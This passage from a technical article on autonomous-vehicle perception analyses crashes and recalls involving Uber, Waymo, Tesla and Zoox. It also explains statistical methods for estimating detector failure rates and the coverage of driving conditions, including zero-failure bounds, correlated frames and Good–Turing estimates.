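Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, to consider jaywalking and to brake even when a collision was unavoidable. It then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the system would have classified the woman correctly when she was 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This shows that the sensor data contained enough information to classify her and brake earlier. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle other pedestrians, because Uber had changed the software with this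 crash in mind.

### Waymo: gates and chains

Waymo's robotaxis, which also carry lidar, have hit gates, chains and parked vehicles. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into these and other incidents. According to EVMagz, the agency described some of the obstacles as "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with such barriers between February and December 2024. None caused an injury. The recall covered the software on 1,212 vehicles. Waymo had replaced it on all of them by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

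The report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or" how it responded to the detection, without saying which. The field for describing the cause contains only "NR", for "not reported". A perception engineer would need to know which, since more training images of chains would not help a car that detects a chain but does not stop.

A thin chain could be difficult for lidar at long range. With the beam spacing from the earlier example, a chain 3 centimetres thick could hang between two rows of points at 40 metres. At 10 metres, the rows are only 3.5 centimetres apart, so the chain would usually return some echoes. A car travelling at 20 km/h needs little more than 5 metres to stop. At that speed, the lidar would probably register the chain in time, and the software would have to recognise a thin line of points as an obstacle. A gate returns far more points, so beam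 spacing is an even less likely explanation for hitting one. (Waymo's sensors may have different spacing, and the report does not give the cars' speeds.)

Waymo says it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement through its internal safety processes before NHTSA's examination began, and that software changes were in progress. Collisions continued during this work, the last on 11 December 2024, when Waymo was already installing the new version. Waymo says the changes made such collisions significantly less likely, so more could still occur.

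A newer recall also involves both detection and response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that may enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The report attributes this to the car wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

### Braking for nothing

Perception errors can also make a car brake on a clear road. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after owners of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars reported sudden slowing while using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. Drivers typically reported losing 16 to 32 km/h within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Many described sunny weather and shadows on the road.

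False detections are a likely explanation, since a dark shadow with sharp edges can resemble an object in a camera image, but NHTSA's report does not establish this. NHTSA notes that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The timing is consistent with radar having helped the software reject false objects, but doesn't prove it. Complaints to NHTSA also rose around a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation.

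After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, or roughly one for every 27 of the 695,000 cars. It found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla released software changes in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this did not mean that the cars had no safety defect.

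The harm from unnecessary braking depends heavily on who is behind the vehicle. NHTSA investigated the robotaxi developer Zoox after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox vehicles that had braked suddenly. Both crashes happened in daylight and within the vehicles' operational design domain. By the time NHTSA closed the case with a recall, it had recorded four rear-end collisions, three with injuries, in a fleet of 258 vehicles. Sudden braking can come from the planner as well as from perception, so these crashes show the harm a false detection could cause but don't establish that one occurred.

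### Separating the causes

The table sorts the main cases by cause. "Possible" marks an inference that the official documents neither confirm nor rule out.

| Case | Sensor limit | Model error | Missing specification | Driver warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility | Glare, fog and dust impaired the cameras, and FSD used no radar | Software missed degraded vision and, in some crashes, the vehicle ahead | Possible: no clear limit on the conditions for using FSD | Absent or too late |
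| Uber, Tempe | None reported | Classification kept changing | No allowance for jaywalking, and the design discarded earlier positions | 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Possible for thin chains | Possible | Possible, in how the car should respond | No driver to warn |
| Tesla, unexpected braking | Possible: cameras had no second sensor to contradict them | Possible false detection of shadows | Possible | Drivers noticed and overrode the braking |

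Tesla had built software to detect degraded vision when it began dropping radar, so it did not need a new method to identify glare or fog as hazards. In ISO 21448's terms, poor visibility was a known condition, but it was still unclear whether the software worked. Although it is easier to see in hindsight, an analyst using STPA could have listed "the alert comes too late for the driver to respond" under wrong timing. Engineers would then have had to measure the delay in real fog, dust and low sun.

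For the Tempe crash, a HAZOP team could have applied the guide word "other than" to the place where pedestrians cross. The vehicle-level analysis that Nolte and colleagues recommend would also have led to a requirement to avoid people anywhere on the road. Neither approach would necessarily have exposed the lost position history. Engineers could have found that by injecting changes of class into the object list of a simulated car and checking whether it still braked. An FMEA of the tracker might have included "loses position history" as a failure mode, but an analyst could easily have left it out because the tracker was designed to discard that history.

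An analyst working through object properties, as in CV-HAZOP or the ontology of Xing and colleagues, would probably have reached "very thin" and so perhaps a chain. A list of the ways people close roads and driveways would have led to the chain faster. For the unexpected braking, the guide word "as well as" suggests a shadow in addition to the real objects on the road. Dropping radar also changed the design, and ISO 21448 would require a new round of analysis after that change.

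These suggestions benefit from hindsight. Before the crash, a chain across a driveway would have been one entry among hundreds, and a company might have ranked it low because such collisions happen at low speed and rarely injure anyone. A crash alone also can't show whether the company's analysts overlooked the condition or listed it and accepted the risk. Waymo's account suggests that the company knew of the problem before NHTSA asked, but doesn't establish whether it knew before the first collision.

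### What a list of crashes leaves out

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes in poor visibility requires the distance that cars drove with FSD in the same conditions. Nine crashes in 10 million kilometres of fog and glare would be 50 times the rate of nine crashes in 500 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024, a period that begins after the fatal crash of November 2023. These figures would separate FSD from manual driving but would not separate fog from clear weather. Judging FSD fairly would also require the crash rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

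The Summon case shows how an incident rate averaged over all conditions can mislead. NHTSA reports that a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions led to an incident. Most sessions presumably took place without snow on the cameras, so the average doesn't show how often the car hits something when the cameras have snow on them.

Investigators also don't hear of every crash. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Consumer complaints don't make up for this, because NHTSA lists none for the poor-visibility investigation, compared with 1,182 for unexpected braking. This is probably largely because drivers notice when the car brakes for nothing, whereas a driver who brakes for a pedestrian the camera has missed may never learn that the system would have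 kept going.

Incident counts can also change with the scope of an inquiry. *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, with no reported injuries. The news report *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* gives 367 reports for the same investigation, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. The count of 22 matches the number of reports NHTSA started with.

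Regulators sometimes use the number of miles a fleet has driven to judge whether incidents have happened that they haven't seen. After a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, NHTSA noted that the company's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. Partly on that basis, the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened. This is a sensible reason to open an investigation, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many incidents there were.

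The largest gap is the lack of data on drives that ended safely. Many Teslas drive towards a low sun every evening, but crash files omit the drives on which FSD detected every pedestrian and those on which it missed one and the driver braked. If FSD works almost every time, the nine crashes may reflect a rare combination of conditions. If drivers regularly have to intervene, the weakness is common and the number of crashes depends mostly on how alert drivers are. To distinguish between these explanations, NHTSA would need a sample of recordings from crash-free drives in glare, fog and dust, with a record of every time the driver took over.

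## Statistical evidence: how much data shows that conditions are covered

Crash records leave out drives that ended safely, so engineers must estimate failure rates from tests or random samples of driving. A test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below some limit, which depends on the number of independent cases in the test.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose engineers want to show that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in low sun. They record n encounters, and the detector finds the pedestrian in every one. If the true miss rate were a, the detector would find the pedestrian in one encounter with probability 1 − a. If the encounters are independent, it would find all n pedestrians with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The engineers want this probability to be no larger than d, the chance they accept of passing a detector that is too poor:

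(1 − a)ⁿ ≤ d

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − a) ≤ ln(d). Since ln(1 − a) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

For a = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the result is −2.9957 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the engineers need 299 encounters without a miss. For small error rates, n is close to 3/a when d is 0.05, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a limit ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many encounters. Halving d while keeping a at 0.01 raises the number only from 299 to 368.

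These numbers apply only if the detector misses no pedestrians during the test. With one miss, the engineers need 473 encounters to support the same claim, and with two they need 628. Even a detector that really misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. The engineers can't retrain the detector on a pedestrian it missed and then repeat the test with the same recordings, because it would have learned from one of them.

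Collecting the encounters may be harder than running the test. If low sun accounts for 0.5% of encounters, a car recording at random needs about 60,000 encounters to collect 299 in low sun. A team can save time by driving west every evening, but must then find out separately how often customers drive in low sun.

### From encounters to miles

The same formula explains why test driving alone was once an impractical way to show that an automated vehicle rarely kills anyone. In *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time. Kalra and Paddock estimated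 that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances they calculated.

The time estimates are now out of date. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported for Waymo, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in under three years. But it would have to do so without a death, and it would already be carrying passengers during that time. Strictly, the result would apply only to the software that drove those miles, and companies change their software often.

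Total mileage also provides little evidence about any one condition. Suppose 1% of the 275 million miles were in low sun. Those 2.75 million death-free miles would support an upper limit of 109 deaths per 100 million miles in that condition, a hundred times the overall limit.

Simulation can supply more cases, but perhaps not enough. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converted the required distance into a number of scenarios, which was about ten times the number that developers could feasibly simulate. Computing has become cheaper since then, but the paper also listed a lack of adequate sensor models as a remaining problem.

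### Moving a threshold from one condition to another

Engineers can set a statistical target for the detector alone, which takes far less data to verify than a target for deaths, but they then have to establish where the result holds. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested this for lidar detection of cars.

Their detector combined four PointPillars networks that differed in their random starting weights, and reported a car only if at least three of them found it. The researchers measured the uncertainty of each detection with two indicators. One rose when the networks disagreed about the position and size of the box, and the other rose when their average confidence fell. The software rejected every detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

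The target was that, on average, no more than 1% of the accepted detections in a frame could be false. The researchers also fixed stricter limits of 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, as well as exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They chose an acceptance threshold for each limit with Learn then Test, a procedure that guarantees with 95% probability that the threshold meets the limit. The guarantee covers only data distributed like the data used to choose the threshold, so the researchers tested the same threshold under a second condition.

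| Change of condition | Data | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, KITTI | 3,769 frames from 45 drives | Near or far, with the boundary at about 35 metres |
| Distance, nuScenes | 6,019 frames from 150 scenes | Near or far, with the boundary at about 21 metres |
| Weather, nuScenes | 4,449 clear and 968 rain frames, all in daylight | Whether the scene description contains the word "rain" |
| Dataset and detector | All the frames above | KITTI or nuScenes, each with its own trained detector |

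The last row is a control because the sensor, city, traffic and detector all change at once. Patel and Jung treated rain and long distance as potential triggering conditions.

For each transfer, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of false detections in the new condition. There were three possible outcomes, illustrated here for the 1% limit:

- **Applicable:** the whole interval is within the limit, for example 0.2% to 0.8%.
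- **Not applicable:** the whole interval is above the limit, for example 1.5% to 3%.
- **Not determined:** the interval extends to both sides of the limit, for example 0.5% to 2%.

They tested every change in both directions, with both indicators and with five random splits of the data into parts for choosing and testing thresholds. At the 1%, 5% and 10% limits, this makes 240 outcomes, but many reuse the same frames, so they are not 240 separate experiments. At the two stricter limits, no condition had enough frames to choose a threshold.

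When Patel and Jung counted every frame as an independent case, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI with the box-disagreement indicator failed on all five divisions, though some transfers between distances failed on one or three. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain, on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds chosen at far distance or in rain passed every time when transferred to near distance or clear weather. A developer who chooses a threshold in easy conditions therefore has more reason to worry that it will fail in other conditions than one who chooses it in hard conditions.

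When the researchers counted each recorded sequence as one case, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided. All five were applicable outcomes on nuScenes at the 10% limit. The apparent failures in rain and at far distance became undetermined.

### Why 40 frames are not 40 tests

Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart. If a detector mistakes a hedge for a car in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next, because the hedge still looks much the same. So the second frame adds little evidence about how often the detector makes such mistakes on other streets.

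A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence related frames contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here, n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each sequence and r is the correlation between the errors in two frames of the same sequence. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames. If r were 0.5 (an invented value), the 6,019 frames would provide as much evidence as about 294 independent frames. That is slightly fewer than the 299 needed at the 1% limit, even before the researchers divided the frames into parts.

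Counting a whole sequence as one case may discard useful evidence, but Patel and Jung consider it the right choice unless someone shows that the frames are independent. Even separate sequences can be related, since several nuScenes scenes may come from the same car on the same rainy afternoon.

At the 1% limit, a developer needs at least 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, because each side of the confidence interval allows an error of only 2.5%. Each condition therefore needs 667 sequences, with no false detections among those accepted. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, only 24 of them in daytime rain. Recording 667 scenes of about 20 seconds each would take less than four hours, but visiting enough different places on enough different rainy days is expensive.

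### The score that did not fall in rain

Developers often judge an uncertainty indicator by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false detection has a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With a confidence threshold chosen in clear weather for the 10% limit, the average share of false detections in a frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, even though the confidence indicator's AUROC was slightly higher in rain (0.856) than in clear weather (0.844).

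AUROC does not depend on the share of detections that are false, which rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain. In an example with invented rates, the threshold accepts 72% of correct detections and 20% of false ones in both kinds of weather. Out of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts about 48 correct ones and 6.6 false ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are false. Out of 100 in rain, it accepts about 42 correct ones and 8.4 false ones, so 17% are false. These percentages match those Patel and Jung measured over all accepted detections together, even though the threshold in the example separates correct from false detections equally well in both kinds of weather.

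The average per frame rose more steeply, from 9% to 17%, because the false detections were also distributed differently across frames. A frame with one false detection among ten accepted detections has a share of 10%, while a frame whose only accepted detection is false has a share of 100%. AUROC does not reflect this distribution either. It did fall at far distance, where the indicators became worse at separating correct from false detections.

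The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the comparison shows that AUROC can hide a problem, but not that rain caused this one.

### Passing by rejecting almost everything

Transferred thresholds that passed at the 1% limit accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the same condition accepted only slightly more, with medians of at most 33%. These rates are low partly because the target counts a frame with no accepted detections as having no false ones, so software that rejects everything passes. With the box indicator, the threshold transferred from KITTI to nuScenes passed because it accepted almost no detections.

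On nuScenes, the detector matched only 40% of the labelled cars before it rejected any detections, although many of the cars it missed were distant or hidden. Keeping 29% of those matches would leave the planner with about one labelled car in nine. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner. For emergency braking, this target matters more than the first.

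Their numbers apply only to cars and to one type of detector, which they trained on nuScenes for about half the usual time. A better detector could keep many more correct detections at the same limit, but it would not need fewer independent sequences.

### Splitting an error rate by condition

With enough data for each condition, a developer can combine the results in a weighted average, as in the earlier example of the detector that missed more people in low sun. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds part of a safety case this way, but uses cautious upper limits instead of measured rates.

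They considered a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, with a PointPillars lidar detector running at ten frames a second. The tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, another five frames without braking lead to a crash, so a dangerous interruption requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, the chance of at least 14 misses is

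P(14 or more) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55. Salay and colleagues estimated p from KITTI frames, separately for crowded scenes (more than ten objects within 40 metres) and all others. They then added a margin to each estimate for the limited sample.

| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
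| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit with 99% confidence interval | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

The total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of it, although they make up 3.5% of frames and had the lower measured miss rate. The detector missed the car in three of the 67 crowded frames, and such a small sample requires a large margin. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same 4.5% miss rate, the total would have been about a ninth as large. The sensible next step would be to record more crowded scenes, since these data don't show that the detector is worse in them.

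The weakest assumption is again independence. Suppose one stopped car in 1,000 looks so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. Those cars alone would cause a dangerous interruption in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated total. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that unusual cars need a different formula.

They suggest using CV-HAZOP to choose the conditions, and weather records or vehicle sales figures to estimate how common each one is.

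### A rare condition inside a good average

The condition with little data in *The missing link* had an ordinary miss rate, but a rare condition can also have a far higher miss rate, as in the invented low-sun figures earlier. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested a camera detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving recordings. The results for people were as follows.

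| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Leaving them out would change the overall share from 65.32% to 65.36%, so nobody could detect the problem from the average.

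These estimates, like the cautious sensor estimates in the BMW example, add one to the count (here, of people found) and two to the total. The added numbers hardly change an estimate based on thousands of people, but they affect an estimate based on a single observation more than the data does. For example, the test set contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, but the estimated share found is 33%. Herd and colleagues therefore give every estimate an uncertainty value, which shrinks as observations accumulate. When they combined the situations into one overall estimate for people, the average was the same as in the simple pooled estimate, but the uncertainty was 21 times as high.

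They list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations that need more testing before deployment. That is right, but the 22 observations already point to a detection rate well below the average. If the observations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people detected is about 8% to 45%. If several of those people appear in the same image, the interval should be wider.

The method works only as well as its list of situations. Herd and colleagues mention that failures may cluster in narrower groups, such as dark clothing at night. They also count a missed person nearby the same as one far away. Dividing the situations further by clothing and distance would help, but would leave fewer observations in each.

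Smith's *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* describes a similar approach for whole vehicles at Kodiak, a driverless truck developer. The company estimates how often each scenario occurs, how likely a collision is when it does, and how severe the collision would be. A lack of evidence raises the estimated risk, which gives Kodiak a reason to collect data where it has little. The account contains no risk figures, so outsiders can't judge the result.

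### Estimating the conditions nobody has recorded

The number of condition types that have appeared exactly once in the data is a clue to how common unlisted conditions are.

Suppose a fleet records 4,000 events, such as unexpected braking or disagreements between sensors, and engineers sort them by cause. Twelve causes appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event has a new cause is

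P(new type) ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events) = 12 / 4,000 = 0.3%

This is because the cause of an event picked at random from the 4,000 is missing from the other 3,999 only if it is one of the 12 causes that appeared once, which happens with probability 12/4,000. The next event on the road has nearly the same probability of having a new cause, since it is compared with 4,000 events instead of 3,999. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while working on the German Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

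The 0.3% estimate is the combined probability of all the missing causes. It could come from one cause that happened not to appear or from a hundred much rarer ones, and some may be harmless. Simple frequencies would give a worse estimate, because they leave no probability for causes that aren't already on the list.

In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to types that have appeared too rarely for a model to learn them, for example fewer than five times. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. The result depended heavily on how finely they divided the data. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement split 14 activities into 78 types and raised the share of poorly covered data. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

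The same would happen with driving data. If "pedestrian in low sun" is one type, a large dataset may contain hundreds of examples. If the type also specifies the coat, the background, the distance and the state of the windscreen, almost every encounter is unique, and the estimated chance that the next one will be a new type approaches 100%. Both results are correct for the types chosen, so a developer could make coverage look good by choosing broad types. The types should be narrow enough that the detector behaves similarly in all examples of one type. The developer has to check this by testing.

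### Collecting every type of scenario

Published work on driving mostly uses a related calculation. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, compare covering every scenario type to completing a set of football stickers. They sort recorded traffic into types, such as lane changes and cut-ins, and add one imaginary type that nobody has seen. They then simulate random draws many times to find how many draws it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one.

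In one example, a dataset has 50,000 scenarios of 45 types. If an unseen type made up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, drawing about 46,600 scenarios would be enough to find every type with 99% probability. The dataset is larger than that, so Hauer and colleagues conclude that it probably isn't missing any type that common. For a type that makes up 1 in 100,000, the simulation estimate rises to about 513,000 scenarios, so data collection would have to continue. Three of the four frequency distributions in the paper, including this one, are fictional.

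This is almost the zero-failure bound again, because the rarest type takes so long to appear that the collector has usually found all the others by then. With a = 0.0001 and d = 0.01, the formula gives about 46,050. With a = 0.00001 and the same d, it gives about 460,500, close to the simulation's results for two of the other distributions. It is unclear why this example needed 11% more.

The calculation gives an upper limit on how common any single missing type can be, while Good–Turing estimates the combined share of all missing types. These can differ greatly when there are many rare types. If a hundred unseen types each made up 1 in 20,000 scenarios, each would be below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would make up 0.5% of scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the same test to motorway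 scenarios grouped by software, so its result also depends on how the software forms the groups.

A developer can also check an existing scenario catalogue against new recordings. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, a method from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), estimates the probability that a random real-world recording fits a scenario in the catalogue. The zero-failure bound gives the sample size. If 299 independent recordings all fit, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of traffic does not fit the catalogue.

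### Where the assumptions fail

All these estimates require independent events, which driving data rarely provide. Text can illustrate the effect, because neighbouring words also depend on each other. *Forking* (2026) compared Good–Turing estimates with the measured share of new word combinations in a large body of text and found the estimates 6% to 14% too low. It gives dependence as one likely reason.

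Counting video frames could make the error much larger. If each rare condition fills 40 frames of a single scene, no condition appears in exactly one frame. The Good–Turing estimate is then zero, no matter how many rare conditions the fleet has not yet encountered. Counting scenes instead would record each of these conditions as seen once.

The next drive must also come from the same mix of roads, seasons and weather as the recordings. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios common in mountains. Similarly, a dataset recorded in summer can pass every completeness test even if it contains no low winter sun.

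Engineers must also recognise a new type when they record one. This is particularly hard in perception because many companies use trained models to label their recordings. If a model misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the recording goes into the database as an empty street in low sun, a type engineers have already seen many times. The failure they are looking for then keeps the estimate low. Having people label a random sample would reduce the problem, as would using a sensor that glare does not affect.

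Some safety arguments use data on human crashes to estimate the share of unknown scenarios. Salay and colleagues suggest a list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States, leaving 0.6% for everything else. This may be reasonable for traffic situations, but it is less convincing for perception, since human drivers seldom brake for a shadow or fail to see someone because of reflective strips.

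Even a correct estimate may be too coarse for a safety target. If new types make up 0.3% of events and the car might fail in all of them, the developer can't claim a failure rate below 0.3% from these data. Reducing the share of new types to one in a million would take millions of events. Searching for failures in simulation is faster. Smith reports that Kodiak's software found in minutes an error in estimating the speed of stalled vehicles that would have taken tens of thousands of miles of driving to appear. But events found by a deliberate search are not a random sample, so engineers can't include them in a Good–Turing estimate.

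*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) argues that engineers can never completely rule out unknown conditions for a system that operates in an open environment, and that a safety case should address them explicitly. Tracking the share of new types after release helps a company do this. If the share stops falling, or rises when the fleet enters a new city, the company's list of conditions no longer matches the roads its cars drive on.
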